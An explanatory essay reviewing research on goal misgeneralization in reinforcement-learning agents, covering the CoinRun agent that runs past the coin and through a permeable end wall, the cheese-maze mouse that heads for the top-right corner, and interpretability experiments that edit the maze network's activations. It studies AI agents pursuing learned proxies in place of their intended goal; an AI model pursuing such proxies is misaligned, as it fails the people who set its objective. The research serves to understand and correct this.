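1. The experimenters made the end wall permeable, so that the character could walk through it.
2. They reasoned that an actor in agreement with the critic would stop at the wall, or come back to it after passing through.
3. In a typical run, the critic's estimate peaked after about 35 steps, when the character was just to the left of the wall.
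4. The actor kept moving right. It went through the wall in all 114 runs in which it got that far.

The agent never stopped or turned back in 114 runs, so the true rate of doing either is probably below 3%. Langosco and colleagues conclude that the actor learned to move right while the critic learned to value the wall, so the actor learned "a non-robust proxy of a non-robust proxy".

The critic forecasts reward, so its high forecast at the wall doesn't mean that the agent wanted to be there and ran past anyway. In training, a wall on the screen meant that the coin was a few steps away, so a high forecast was correct. The scenery beyond the wall was new, and the critic's estimates there are not very informative. The actor also doesn't use the critic when it chooses a move. Still, anyone who had inferred the agent's goal from its critic would have predicted the wrong behaviour in all 114 of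 those runs.

In training, a successful level also ended the moment the agent touched the coin, so the agent never had a reason to stop there or any experience of what to do next. This weakens the result a little, because an agent trying to reach the coin might also run past it, as a sprinter runs through the finishing line. But an agent that needed to be at the coin would have turned back, and this one did not.

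### Whether a direction can be an end

An end, in the sense used here, is a state of affairs, so something must count as reaching it. Moving right has no state that would count as reaching it, because the character can always go further unless something blocks it.

Moving right can also be described as pursuing an end, "be as far right as possible". In an ordinary level, an agent with this end would stop against the far wall. If the wall were permeable, the agent could get further right, so it would walk through, just as the real agent did. The wall test therefore rules out the wall as the agent's end, but it doesn't show whether the agent was trying to get as far right as it could or simply had a steady tendency to move that way.

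A learned tendency to move right explains the agent's behavior at the end of the level better than an end of being as far right as possible. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, show their agent pressed against a solid end wall, jumping indefinitely, with the coin in plain view behind it. If its end was to be as far right as possible, it had already succeeded, and that end doesn't explain the jumping. If it had learned to move right and to jump when something stood in the way, we would expect it to jump at the last wall.

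The scrolling picture supports the same conclusion. Because of the scrolling, Langosco's agent could not see the end for much of the level. It also had no memory, so its moves there can only have been responses to the scenery around it. Shah's agents had a memory, but remembering the ground they had already covered would not show them the end of a new level. The network's weights could have encoded a destination, as the fact that the end is always to the right, but a rule to go right would contain the same fact and produce the same moves.

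A person with a compass can head for a city that is out of sight. To test whether the city matters to them, we could set them down on its far side and see whether they change course. The permeable wall provided a similar test for the agent. Once the agent had passed through, the end wall lay to its left for the first time, yet it kept going right, much as an overtrained rat in a plus-maze repeats its old turn when started from the opposite arm. This is what we would expect from a habit, but it isn't conclusive, because the strange scenery beyond the wall may have played a part.

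### Whether the agent registers the coin

Saying that the agent ran past the coin "instead of" collecting it suggests that the agent had two options and took the one it preferred, which would require the coin to affect its behaviour.

Armstrong and colleagues measured how often their agent collected randomly placed coins and compared that rate with that of a baseline that switched at random between going right, jumping right, and moving right and down. They also tested two agents trained with their own method, ACE (Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation).

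| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Blind baseline | 55.50% |
| Standard trained agent | 59.13% |
| ACE, pursuing both candidate goals | 65.42% |
| ACE, told which goal was right | 71.70% |

The standard agent beat the baseline by 3.63 percentage points. It played 50,000 test levels, so the margin of error on its score is about 0.4 points, and the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. But the baseline could not see anything, including the enemies and the lava. Armstrong and colleagues think the trained agent may have done better only because it survived longer and so ran into more coins by accident.

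A fairer comparison would hide only the coin. Shah and colleagues did this in *Goal Misgeneralization* by testing the same agents in levels with an invisible coin. The agents earned almost exactly the same reward as when they could see it. This is the best evidence that they collected coins by accident, because their skill at avoiding hazards was the same in both conditions.

One result points weakly in the other direction. Langosco and colleagues worked out how often an agent that ignored the coin would miss it and go on to the end, and their agent did so somewhat less often. The coin may have attracted it, but at most slightly. The two groups used different baselines, as an author of the earlier paper confirmed to Armstrong and colleagues, so their figures can't be compared directly.

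Agents trained with ACE, a proprietary method from the company Aligned AI, do pursue the coin. The agent first gathered images from 50 levels with moved coins, without any information about rewards. The algorithm compared these with its training images and produced two candidate reward functions, one for reaching the end and one for getting the coin. A person could then pick the right one from a pair of pictures. The agent trained for another 100,000 steps on the new levels, using its own estimate of the reward. Where the standard agent kept jumping at the wall, the ACE agent went back for the coin.

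The standard agent's internals complicate this picture. Hilton and colleagues found a feature that responded strongly to coins. It was in the third of their network's five convolutional layers, which scan the image for visual patterns. The network once mistook a curved yellow-brown shape beside a wall for a coin, and the critic's estimate of success rose from 95% to 98% for a single step. So that network could detect coins, and its detections affected its forecast.

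But every level ended with both a coin and a long wall, so it is hard to say how much each contributed. Hilton and colleagues give the example of a forecast that should rise by 2% when the end comes into view. The network could add 1% for each, or add 3% for the coin and subtract 1% for the wall, with much the same effect. When the Koch group ran this published network on levels with moved coins, it also went past them to the end. In those levels, the group could no longer find a feature that picked out coins whatever the surroundings. Their levels came from a slightly different version of the game, without the shaded squares that showed the network how fast the character was moving, so the coin's position was not the only change.

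In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024), Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues let a misgeneralizing CoinRun agent ask for help from an expert, a second agent they had trained on randomly placed coins. At first the agent asked whenever it was unsure which action to take. It rarely asked when it met a coin in the middle of a level, and mostly asked at the far right wall, after it had missed the coin.

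Trinh and colleagues suggest that the agent may have realised at that point that the coin was missing. A simpler explanation is that training levels ended there, so the agent had never learned what to do next. Asking for help at random moments worked better than asking when unsure, probably because some random requests came early enough to be useful.

They then trained two helper policies directly on the test levels. At each step, a helper chose between the agent's own action and the expert's. One helper received the raw image, and the other received only the agent's inner features, the values in the last layer before its output. The image helper chose the expert's action 11.4% of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The feature helper chose it 6.1% of the time with the coin present and 13.4% with it absent. The feature helper seemed to detect ledges, where the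 coin often lay and where the expert could choose the right jump.

Trinh and colleagues conclude from this that the agent's internal state does not capture the coin's existence, which goes a little further than their experiment supports. The helper that read the inner features still performed extremely well, better even than the expert playing alone, so using a faint trace of the coin in those features would have improved its performance little. The features also came from the end of the network, where information irrelevant to choosing an action has probably been lost, whereas Hilton and colleagues found their coin detector much earlier. The evidence fits best with an agent that may detect the coin in its early layers but barely uses that information to choose its actions. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) later introduced a benchmark for deciding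 when to hand over control, covering several kinds of environment.

An agent like that has not chosen the end of the level over the coin. If a man walks to work past a shop that has just started giving away bread, and he never looks up, we can't infer that he prefers the office to the bread, because the bread had no effect on what he did. We would need to see the offer make a difference, for instance by drawing him in on days when the office was closed. Removing the coin changes almost nothing about what the CoinRun agent does. We can therefore learn from its behaviour which features guide it, but very little about how it ranks the coin against the end of the level. The cheese maze is a better place to look for a ranking, because the network there does represent the rewarded object.

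### Obstacles as a test of flexible means

An agent that can't perceive the coin could still have reaching the right-hand side of the level as its end. The best argument that the CoinRun agent has this end is how skillfully it gets there. No two levels need the same sequence of moves, and the agent adjusts its jumps to whatever lies ahead. Koch and colleagues describe this as a robust capability used to pursue the wrong objective. If an end is something for which an agent changes its means, reaching the right-hand side seems to be one of this agent's ends.

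But the agent's means varied just as much in training. The test levels came from the same generator, with the same saws, enemies and pits, and only the coin's position was different. The agent had already been rewarded many times for every kind of jump it made in the test.

Hilton and colleagues measured how much of this skill comes from practice on varied levels. They trained agents on different numbers of levels, two for each number, and tested them on levels they had not seen:

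| Training levels | Unseen levels completed |
|---|---|
| 100 | 62–64% |
| 1,000 | 73–75% |
| 10,000 | about 97% |
| 100,000 | about 99% |

The agents trained on 100 levels completed nearly all of them, and the critic seemed to have memorised how many steps remained in each. With 100,000 levels, memorising was no longer enough, and the network learned to recognise the objects. These agents were more flexible, but they became so because training rewarded the right response to each kind of obstacle in many arrangements, so their flexibility may amount to a large set of habits.

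Hilton and colleagues also edited the network's weights by hand to blind it to particular hazards. After they removed the feature that detected saws, deaths from saws rose from 0.37% to 12.76% of levels, while deaths from other causes hardly changed. Removing the feature for enemies moving left had a similarly specific effect. These edits show how the network perceives hazards, but they don't establish that the agent is a bundle of separate reflexes, because an agent determined to reach the end would also run into saws it couldn't see.

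Changes that go beyond the training levels would be more informative, but the agent's skill is fragile under such changes. In a presentation of their work, Langosco and colleagues show that changing only the picture's contrast makes the CoinRun agent fail outright. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) reports a similar weakness in agents that play other video games. When the experimenters simplified the games in ways that don't lower people's scores, the agents often did worse. Agents that received a list of objects instead of raw pixels coped with changes of colour, but still failed under most changes to the gameplay.

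These failures show that the agent's competence depends on familiar cues, which makes that competence much weaker evidence of an end than it seemed. As with the rats that missed the shortcut, the failures don't show that the agent has no end.

A better test would keep the same cues but require a different response to them. Suppose a level had a barrier too high to jump, and the only way around it began some distance back to the left. An agent trying to get as far right as possible should turn back, while one with a tendency to move right should stay at the barrier and keep jumping. The game's controls allow an agent to turn back, and the ACE agent did so to get its coin, although it had extra training on levels where coins could lie behind it. Langosco, Shah, Armstrong, Trinh and their colleagues do not report a test with such a barrier. The closest case is the solid wall at the end of the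 level, where the standard agent kept jumping with the coin behind it.

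## The cheese maze: when the agent goes to the corner and when to the cheese

In the cheese maze, the position of the cheese does affect where the agent goes, so we can ask how the agent ranks the cheese against the place where the cheese used to be. The agent is a mouse that starts at the bottom left of a maze and receives a reward of 10 for reaching the cheese, which ends the episode. The mazes range from 3 to 25 squares across, and each has exactly one route between any two squares. At every step the agent gets a picture of the whole maze, whereas the CoinRun agent saw only its surroundings.

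Langosco and colleagues trained agents on two versions of this task. In the simpler version, the cheese was always in the exact top-right corner. When they then placed the cheese at random, the agent ignored it and went to the corner. In the other version, they placed the cheese at random within a square region at the top right and varied its width from 1 to 16. Agents trained with larger regions found randomly placed cheese more often, but they kept using the corner as a proxy until the region was quite large. This somewhat surprised the researchers, because the corner was no longer a perfect guide to the cheese.

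Mini and colleagues later analysed these networks. Those trained with the cheese in a region one or two squares wide did not pursue cheese outside the top-right 5×5 squares. Mini and colleagues mainly studied the agent trained with the cheese anywhere in that 5×5 region. They present it as a case of goal misgeneralization, yet it reached the cheese in 71.4% of the test mazes where it had to choose between the cheese and the corner.

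### Why a place is better evidence than a direction

The CoinRun agent could earn its whole reward by moving right and jumping over whatever was in the way. In a maze, an agent that always pushed up and right would soon get stuck in a dead end, because the route to the corner can lead left or down for a while. The route also differs from maze to maze, so a fixed sequence of moves wouldn't work either. The successful runs have only their destination in common. Unlike "right", the corner is also a state of affairs that the agent can reach.

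Mini and colleagues also worked out which move the agent would make from every square of a maze, including squares far from its usual route. In one example, the moves led to the cheese from nearby squares and along a path towards the top right from elsewhere. Checking every square resembles the new-start test, although the agent probably wandered over many of the distant squares early in training.

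An agent could still reach the corner without having it as an end. Suppose training taught it to take, at every fork, the branch that reaches furthest up and to the right. Because these mazes have no loops, this rule would lead it to the corner. A cruder rule based only on the first few squares of each branch would often work too, but it would fail when a branch started toward the corner and then hit a dead end, while the route to the corner began by going down.

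The agent's mistakes give this account some support. It often stopped short of the corner, in one case settling towards the bottom right, and in some mazes it went to neither the corner nor the cheese. An agent whose end was the exact corner should have kept going. But this agent was trained with the cheese placed anywhere in a 5×5 region, so it had no reason to learn to stop on one particular square.

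*Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy*, a 2023 study of the same network, gives some idea of how the network chooses. Many channels in the last convolutional layer (a channel is a grid of values that the network computes from the picture) amount to an instruction to go up, right, down or left. These instructions lead to the cheese when it is inside the training region, but often lead to the top right when it is elsewhere. They follow the maze's actual path, so the network does more than favour moving up and right. It is harder to tell whether the network first picks a destination or only compares branches, since either would produce the same instructions.

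These mazes have only one route to each square, so experimenters can't block it and see whether the agent finds a detour, which would normally help to answer the question. They would first have to add loops, which the agent never encountered in training.

### What predicts the turn at a fork

A *decision square* is the fork at which the route to the cheese and the route to the corner separate. Mini and colleagues ran the 5×5 agent in 10,000 random mazes and kept the 5,239 that had a decision square and had the cheese outside the training region. They then used logistic regression, which gives each feature of a maze a weight and turns the weighted sum into a probability, to predict whether the agent would get the cheese. In each of ten rounds, they fitted the weights on 80% of the mazes and tested them on the rest. Their main analysis used three features:

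- the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top-right corner
- the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese
- the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese

The agent was less likely to get the cheese when any of these distances was larger. Together, the distances predicted the outcome correctly in 82.4% of mazes, compared with 71.4% for always guessing that the agent gets the cheese. This is about 38% fewer errors. Some of the remaining errors are probably unavoidable, because the agent chooses each move at random according to the probabilities its policy assigns.

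Mini and colleagues take this predictability as evidence that the agent pursues different goals in different contexts. Predictability alone doesn't establish that, since an agent that always wanted the cheese and the corner equally would also tend to go to whichever was nearer. It matters more which features do the predicting. Mini and colleagues measured this by leaving out one feature at a time:

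| Features used | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| All three | 82.4% |
| Without cheese-to-corner distance | 75.9% |
| Without steps to the cheese | 81.9% |
| Without straight-line distance to the cheese | 81.7% |
| None (always guess "cheese") | 71.4% |

The distance from the cheese to the corner matters most to where the agent goes. This is odd if the cheese is an end in itself, because cheese far from the corner gives the same reward, but it makes more sense given the agent's training. A follow-up post, *Behavioral statistics for a maze-solving agent*, by Peli Grietzer and Alex Turner (2023), two of Mini's co-authors, points out that the agent learned to turn off towards cheese almost entirely at forks inside the training region, where the cheese was close to both the mouse and the corner. In the test mazes, the agent seems more drawn to the cheese the more its situation resembles those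 forks. A habit should likewise weaken as fewer of its familiar cues are present.

By contrast, the agent's travel distance to the corner did not predict its choice by itself. An agent comparing two distances should choose the cheese more often when the corner is far away. In their first analysis, published in March 2023, Mini and colleagues found an effect in that direction when they combined this distance with the other three. They had expected the opposite, and the effect was dismissed in the follow-up as a statistical artifact.

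### Does seeing the cheese nearby trigger pursuit?

Suppose the cheese is ten steps away in each of two mazes, but in one the path doubles back, so the cheese is just behind a wall and looks close to the mouse in the picture. An agent that wants the cheese and prefers to get it early has no reason to treat the two mazes differently. If the value V of a reward is multiplied by a factor γ with every step, cheese that is d steps away is worth γ^d × V, regardless of its straight-line distance.

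Yet straight-line distance still helped to predict the agent's choice after Mini and colleagues controlled for the number of steps. They concluded that visual closeness to the cheese activates the agent's pursuit of it. On this account, the cheese works partly as a cue that triggers a stronger response when it looks nearer. Turner had proposed looking for this effect before the project began, so it wasn't just a pattern that someone noticed afterwards.

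The two distances usually rise and fall together, which makes their weights uncertain. Grietzer and Turner report a correlation of 0.886 between the distances. This gives a variance inflation factor of 1 / (1 − 0.886²) = 4.65, so the variance of each weight is 4.65 times what it would be if the distances were uncorrelated. Statisticians commonly treat a factor above 4 as a warning, because even the sign of a weight may then be misleading.

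The effect passed some of their checks. When they repeated the regression on 200 random subsets of the features, the weight on straight-line distance to the cheese never changed sign. (One table in the later paper gives this weight as positive, but the accompanying text says it stayed stable, so this is probably a misprint.) But in a second batch of 10,000 runs, leaving the feature out did not reduce accuracy. Mini and colleagues also ran smaller regressions on 13 of the networks, with about 550 mazes for each. The weights on path length and on the cheese's distance from the corner were negative for all 13. The weight on straight-line distance to the cheese was negative for nine, zero for three and positive for one.

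Grietzer and Turner therefore have low confidence in the effect, and in hindsight Turner would not have made it a headline result. They are much more confident about path length, because they also edited mazes by hand. Adding steps between the fork and the cheese, while keeping the straight-line distances fixed, reliably made the agent less likely to turn towards the cheese. They looked only at the first move after the fork, because an agent that moves partly at random has more chances to go astray on a longer path. It would therefore reach distant cheese less often even if its goal of reaching the cheese were just as strong.

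If the straight-line effect is real, it could also reflect a limit on the agent's skill. A convolutional network combines information from neighbouring parts of the picture first, and combines information from distant parts only in later layers. Cheese that is far from the mouse in the picture may therefore be harder to connect with the mouse's next move. The agent could have reaching the cheese as an end and still be worse at pursuing it from a distance.

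Grietzer and Turner considered whether a single set of preferences could explain the firmer results. In their model, the agent gains something on every turn for being near the corner, gains a fixed amount for touching the cheese, and doesn't know that the cheese ends the episode. Such an agent might fetch cheese near the corner because it would give up little to do so. Grietzer and Turner doubt that this model would fit the detailed data, but they had not tested it. They also suspect that the agent's priorities change as it moves through a maze, so it could head for the corner from one square and for the cheese from the next, even though the worth of each stayed the same. Statistics taken only at the fork can't show whether this happens, because they record one choice per maze.

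### Why the corner was never the whole goal

Turner has argued that people describe the 5×5 agent too loosely when they say it learned to go to the corner. The rule "go to the top-right square" earns the full reward when the cheese is always in that square, but it usually fails when the cheese can be anywhere in the top-right 5×5 region. "Go to the top-right region" also falls short, because it doesn't specify what to do on arrival. By the end of training this agent reached the cheese in nearly every episode, so it must have learned something about the cheese as well.

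He concludes that the network learned several tendencies, which vary in strength with the situation and earned the reward only in combination. He also thinks this counts against a common picture of training, in which reward first limits the options to policies that earn as much as possible and the learner's biases only decide among those. If that picture were right, he argues, 5×5 training should have produced an agent that always goes to the cheese.

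The first of these arguments is sound, but the second goes too far. A policy of going to the cheese when it is near the corner, and to the corner otherwise, would also have earned full reward in 5×5 training, so that training would not favour a policy of always seeking the cheese over this one. The result rules out the corner as the only end that training installed, but it leaves open whether the agent has two ends, two habits, or one of each.

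### The detour test

A detour test can show whether a proxy influences an agent's choices. Experimenters place a second thing off the agent's route to the first and vary how far out of its way the agent must go to reach it. If the agent never turns aside, however short the detour, it probably doesn't care about the second thing or doesn't perceive it. If it turns aside more often as the detour gets shorter, the second thing influences its choice. The agent also takes detours in the blocked-route test, but there it has only one target.

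The agent faces such a choice at every decision square in the cheese maze, and it responds to both targets. Mini and colleagues also found channels that track the cheese's position. How far the agent will detour for the cheese varies. In one maze from the March 2023 post, the mouse went four squares out of its way to get cheese near the corner. In another, it wouldn't go two squares out of its way for cheese that was further from the corner, even though this cheese was closer to the mouse in a straight line. In a third, it passed within three squares of the cheese and carried on to the top right.

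These cases make it hard to say that the agent has a fixed preference between the cheese and the corner. Reaching the cheese ends the episode, so the mouse gives up the corner when it fetches the cheese, and it does this in some places but not in others. Being drawn to the cheese also doesn't by itself make the cheese an end for the mouse. A moth will leave its course for a lamp, and how strongly it is drawn depends on how the lamp looks from where the moth is. The detour test can show that the cheese affects the mouse's choice in a way that the coin hardly did in CoinRun, but not whether the mouse would find new means of reaching it.

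According to *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy*, some of the network's components favour moving towards the cheese and others favour moving towards the corner. The network adds up their contributions, and the mouse makes the move with the larger total. This is close to the reductionist picture, although a person who wanted two things and could have only one might choose in a similar way.

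### Would slightly different training produce a plain cheese-seeker?

A commenter on Grietzer and Turner's post suspected that all these findings depended on an unusual training set. The commenter predicted that if the cheese had sometimes been in the bottom-right corner too, the agent would almost always have found it in the test. Another suggestion was to keep 25 possible cheese positions but scatter them over the whole maze. On this view, the mixture of tendencies is a sign of incomplete training, and a modest change to the training set would produce an agent that simply seeks cheese.

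Turner replied that many modest changes would not do this. Even the agent trained on a 15×15 region sometimes went to the corner, although a region that size covers many mazes entirely. He didn't think the network was too weak, since a version with a quarter as many channels per layer also learned to get the cheese every time in training. But he agreed that scattering the 25 positions had a good chance of producing an agent closer to one drawn to cheese everywhere.

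Abdel Sadek and colleagues ran experiments that bear on this exchange, though they did not set out to settle it. They study what they call a proxy-distinguishing distribution shift, in which levels that separate the proxy from the true goal are rarer in training than after deployment. In their Cheese in the Corner environment, a mouse moves through a 13×13 grid with randomly scattered walls. They placed the cheese at random in a share α of the training levels and in the top-left corner in the rest. They varied α from one in 100,000 to one in ten, and also tried 0 and 1. They then tested all the agents on levels with the cheese placed at random.

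Ordinary training draws levels from this fixed mixture. The alternative tested aims for *minimax expected regret*. Regret is the gap between the reward a policy gets in a level and the most any policy could get there. An adversary looks for levels with high regret, and the agent trains on them to reduce it. When moved cheese is rare, an agent that always goes to the corner loses little reward in ordinary training, but it could lose nearly all of it if an adversary picked only levels with moved cheese.

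If the agent can see the whole level, some policy is optimal in every level, so the lowest possible worst-case regret is zero. A policy within ε of that minimum is therefore guaranteed an average regret of at most ε on any mixture of levels, including the one it meets after deployment. In practice, adversaries search the levels less thoroughly. One method stores and replays high-regret levels, while another, ACCEL, also makes edited copies of them. Both estimate regret using the best result so far in a level or, in an idealised version, the true optimum.

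In Cheese in the Corner, ordinary training produced corner-seeking agents until roughly 10% of the levels had the cheese away from the corner. All the regret-based methods produced cheese-seeking agents when the share was 1%, and some did so with less. ACCEL with the idealised estimates did so at every share above zero tested. When no levels had the cheese elsewhere, the standard version of ACCEL had no such levels to copy, but a version whose edits could put the cheese anywhere still succeeded.

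The study's other two environments gave different thresholds. In Cheese on a Dish, where the proxy is a dish that usually holds the cheese, ordinary training needed the cheese and dish to be apart in only about 1% of levels. Ordinary training did a little better when run for 1.5 billion steps instead of 200 million, but most of the regret-based methods still outperformed it. Keys and Chests was harder for the adversaries. ACCEL did worse there than ordinary training when it used estimates based on past results, because agents rarely achieved a high score by chance and the estimates misidentified the levels agents could learn most from.

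These results support one of the commenter's points, that corner-seeking is easy to remove if training includes enough levels in which it clearly fails. Similarly, moving the coin in 2% of CoinRun levels removed much of the misgeneralization. The cheese results also support Turner's doubts about modest changes, since moving the cheese in 1% of levels was not enough under ordinary training in the corner task. Where the cheese goes seems to matter as well as how often it moves. In the original 5×5 training, the cheese was usually outside the exact corner but always near it, and a corner tendency survived. In Cheese in the Corner, moving the cheese in a much smaller share of levels was enough when it could be anywhere. The mazes and the agents' inputs differ, so this comparison is only suggestive.

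The resulting agents may not simply be cheese-seekers. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested one agent from each kind of training with the cheese in 122 positions, keeping the walls and the mouse's starting point fixed. Agents trained with the better methods collected the cheese in more positions, but some agents had blind spots where they failed to collect it. We would expect this if an agent had learned responses to many arrangements without learning to seek cheese wherever it was. An agent with no blind spots might simply have learned more of these responses. The guarantee can't settle whether an agent seeks cheese, because it concerns only how much reward a policy gets.

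## Inside the cheese-maze network: what editing its activations shows

The mouse's routes aren't enough to tell whether the cheese is an end for it, so Mini and colleagues also looked inside the network for a representation of its target that they could edit by hand.

The network is a series of layers. The first receives the picture of the maze, and each later layer computes new values, called *activations*, from those of the layer before. Activations change with every picture, unlike the network's weights, which stay fixed after training. In a convolutional layer, the activations form grids called *channels*, laid out roughly like the picture, so a value at the top left of a channel depends mainly on the top left of the maze. Mini and colleagues worked about halfway through the network, where there are 128 channels of 16 by 16 values, or 32,768 activations.

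An *activation edit* changes some of these values while the network runs. The later layers then compute the next move from the edited values, using the same weights.

A satellite navigation system shows why this could be evidence of an end. If someone changes the destination, the system uses the same map to give a route to the new place from wherever the car is. A network with a variable that works like the destination would keep its target separate from its skill at finding routes, so one change to the target would alter its moves throughout the maze. If the network had only a separate habit for each fork, an experimenter would have to change the habits one by one. However, a general habit of approaching cheese would also respond to an edit that changed where the cheese seemed to be.

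### Eleven channels that follow the cheese

Mini and colleagues moved the cheese around a maze and watched the activations in the network's channels. In channel 55, positive values appeared at the cheese and moved with it, while the values elsewhere were mostly negative. They identified 11 such channels out of 128 by eye.

A channel could follow the cheese without having any effect on the mouse. To check, they used a method called resampling:

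1. They ran the network on one maze and noted its most likely move at the decision square.
2. They ran it on a second maze with different walls and recorded the values of the 11 channels.
3. They ran it on the first maze again, replacing those channels with the recorded values.

They did this for 200 mazes. The most likely move changed at 40% of decision squares when the cheese was in a different place in the second maze, but at only 11% when the cheese was in the same place.

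Even moving the real cheese wouldn't change every choice, so 40% is not necessarily low for channels that are supposed to carry the target's position. The cheese's new position might lie along the same branch, or so far from the corner that the mouse would ignore it. In the published examples, the mouse generally went to the substituted position when that position was near the corner. When the position was at the bottom right, the mouse usually went to the top right instead. The 11% shows that the channels also carry some other information about the maze, as Mini and colleagues acknowledge.

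They also measured how much the probabilities of the mouse's moves changed on average over every open square of 30 mazes. For comparison, they did the same with 11 other channels chosen at random:

| Channels replaced | Cheese in the same place | Cheese placed at random |
|---|---|---|
| 11 cheese-tracking channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| 11 other channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

The cheese's position mattered only for the cheese-tracking channels, but the difference was modest. In their original post on the network, the researchers say Turner had expected a stronger result. They also point out that an average over all squares can't distinguish many tiny changes from a few large ones at important squares. The test at the forks is therefore more informative, since the two targets require different moves there.

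### Sending the mouse to a chosen square

In one experiment, Mini and colleagues changed a single activation in channel 55 to +5.5, about nine times the value that normally marks the cheese. The mouse often ignored the real cheese and went to the part of the maze that matched the activation's position. It still followed the corridors, so the edit had changed its destination without damaging its ability to get around.

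To measure this control, they removed the cheese and targeted each open square in turn. For each square, they multiplied the probabilities of the moves along the shortest path and took the *n*th root, where *n* is the number of moves. This gives a typical probability per move, so long and short paths can be compared. In mazes 13 squares across, the average was 0.647 when they edited only channel 55. It rose to 0.695 when they edited all 11 channels, using a much smaller value of +1.0 in each.

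These figures are average probabilities per move, so they don't show that the mouse reaches the target about two-thirds of the time. If every move on a ten-step path had a probability of 0.647, the mouse would walk straight to the target about 1.3% of the time (0.647^10). At 0.695, it would do so about 2.6% of the time. It would reach the target more often than that, because it could pause or take a wrong turn and still arrive. The averages also combine squares that the mouse reaches easily with squares that it hardly ever reaches, but they are useful for comparing one edit with another.

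Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than either edit. Mini and colleagues infer that the network has other cheese-seeking circuits they did not find. The edits may also have worked less well because they were crude. Real cheese changes the values in many channels together, in patterns that the later layers received throughout training, and an isolated value of +5.5 resembles none of those patterns.

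### Where the control runs out

The experimenters could not send the mouse everywhere. Their edits became less effective the farther the target square was from the route between the start and the top-right corner. For the largest mazes, one researcher guessed that editing about 11 activations would succeed around 50% of the time for the top left and 14% for the bottom right. The mouse also tended to be harder to control in smaller mazes, and Turner did not know why.

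Part of this pattern arises because the mouse already tends to go towards the corner and needs little redirection to reach a square along the way. Mini and colleagues allowed for this by dividing the score after an edit by the score without one. The edits raised the score at every distance from the route to the corner, so they had some influence even where they rarely succeeded.

The mouse also tends to ignore real cheese that is far from the corner. An edited activation therefore has much the same limits as real cheese, which suggests that the edit changes the cheese's apparent location but not how strongly the mouse responds to cheese there. It seems that the mouse has a destination of sorts, but that its route depends on other things too.

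### A record of where the cheese is

A reader of the original post asked why channel 55 should count as part of the agent's motivation, since it might only record where the cheese is, and that record should change when the cheese moves. The researchers replied that by "cheese-seeking motivation" they meant the part of the computation that attracts the mouse to a place, normally the cheese's location. On this definition, changing the recorded position changes the motivation. They added that motivation must eventually reduce to parts that do not look like motivation on their own.

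They are right about the last point, but the reader's distinction still matters. If someone puts on distorting glasses and reaches two inches to the left of a cup, we learn that their reach depends on where the cup appears to be, but not whether they want a drink or are reaching out of habit.

Another of the team's experiments supports the reader's interpretation. Mini and colleagues ran the network on the same maze with and without cheese, with the mouse at the start both times, and subtracted the activations without cheese from those with it. They then subtracted the result, which they called the cheese vector, from the network's activations at every step, wherever the mouse was. Across 100 mazes, the median probability of turning towards the cheese at the decision square fell from 0.81 to 0.03. Random changes of a similar size made the mouse's moves incoherent, so subtracting the vector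 had a more specific effect than disrupting the network.

Adding the vector had almost no effect on how often the mouse sought cheese, though it should have increased cheese-seeking if the vector represented a general desire for cheese. A vector from one maze worked in another only if the cheese was within about two squares of its original position. In many mazes, subtracting the vector had the same effect as removing the cheese from the picture, though in a few the resulting moves differed. Subtracting it therefore seems mainly to hide cheese at a particular spot from the mouse, much as Hilton and colleagues blinded a CoinRun agent to saws.

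Turner also tried the method on the other 14 networks that Langosco and colleagues had trained, each with the cheese placed in a region of a different size. It worked on all the networks that ever went out of their way for cheese, although the result was ambiguous for the one trained on a 2×2 region.

### The corner is harder to find

All 11 of these channels track the cheese, the intended target. The researchers know much less about which parts of the network produce the tendency to go to the corner. They could move the cheese target around the maze by editing channel 55, but they found no channel that let them do the same with the corner target.

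The researchers did find a way to strengthen the mouse's attraction to the top-right corner. Grietzer had noticed that the attraction was stronger when the maze had an open path extending further into that corner. So Turner opened such a path in a maze, ran the network with and without it, and took the difference in activations as a "top-right vector". Adding this vector to the network's activations often drew the mouse to the corner. In one maze, the mouse normally settled well below the corner but went all the way when the vector was added.

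Subtracting the top-right vector had almost no effect, whereas subtraction was the operation that worked for the cheese vector. This difference is hard to explain if the top-right vector controls how much the mouse wants to reach the corner, because subtracting it should then have weakened the mouse's tendency to go there. Like the cheese vector, it may instead affect what the network registers about the maze, in this case whether a path to the corner is open.

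One of Turner's transfers suggests that the top-right vector represents the corner as a place in the picture. The vector usually worked in other mazes, but one from a tiny maze drew the mouse to the middle of a much larger maze. Tiny mazes sit in the centre of the picture with thick walls around them, so their top-right corner is near the middle of the picture. The mouse may have gone to where the tiny maze's corner had been, but this is a single example.

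Trim and Grayston (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, tested the corner tendency by removing the cheese. In one such maze, the network gave moving up a probability of more than 80%. In another, the mouse could move up, or move left and get closer to the corner, and the network gave moving left a probability of 96%. A simple tendency to move up can't explain this, although a learned rule for comparing the branches at a fork still could.

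Trim and Grayston also considered whether the corner might be a subgoal, a place the mouse visits on its way to the cheese. They put the mouse in the corner with a straightforward path to the cheese on its left. It moved down with a probability of about 51% and left with a probability of less than 10%, which counts against the subgoal idea. The mouse also did not reliably stay in the corner, though its training had given it no reason to stay there. Each of these tests used only one maze.

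The corner tendency may be harder to locate partly because it is harder to manipulate. An experimenter can move the cheese without changing anything else, but moving the corner means changing the walls or the size of the maze. Training may also have spread the tendency across weights throughout the network, so that no single group of activations represents it. The failure to find a corner variable is therefore weak evidence that none exists.

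### Channels for "up" and "right"

By the last convolutional layer, the information is closer to a choice of move. *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze-solving policy network* began with two mazes that differed by one wall. To reach the cheese, the mouse had to go up in the first maze and right in the second. Channel 121's activations added up to 36.7 in the first and 1.9 in the second. This led to a search for similar cases in random mazes, with the mouse at the decision square.

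The study looked at mazes 25 squares across in which the channel's total was above 30:

| | Mouse most likely goes up | Cheese is up | Corner is up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the training region | 99.7% | 99.5% | 0.5% |
| Cheese elsewhere | 95.1% | 39.1% | 60.9% |

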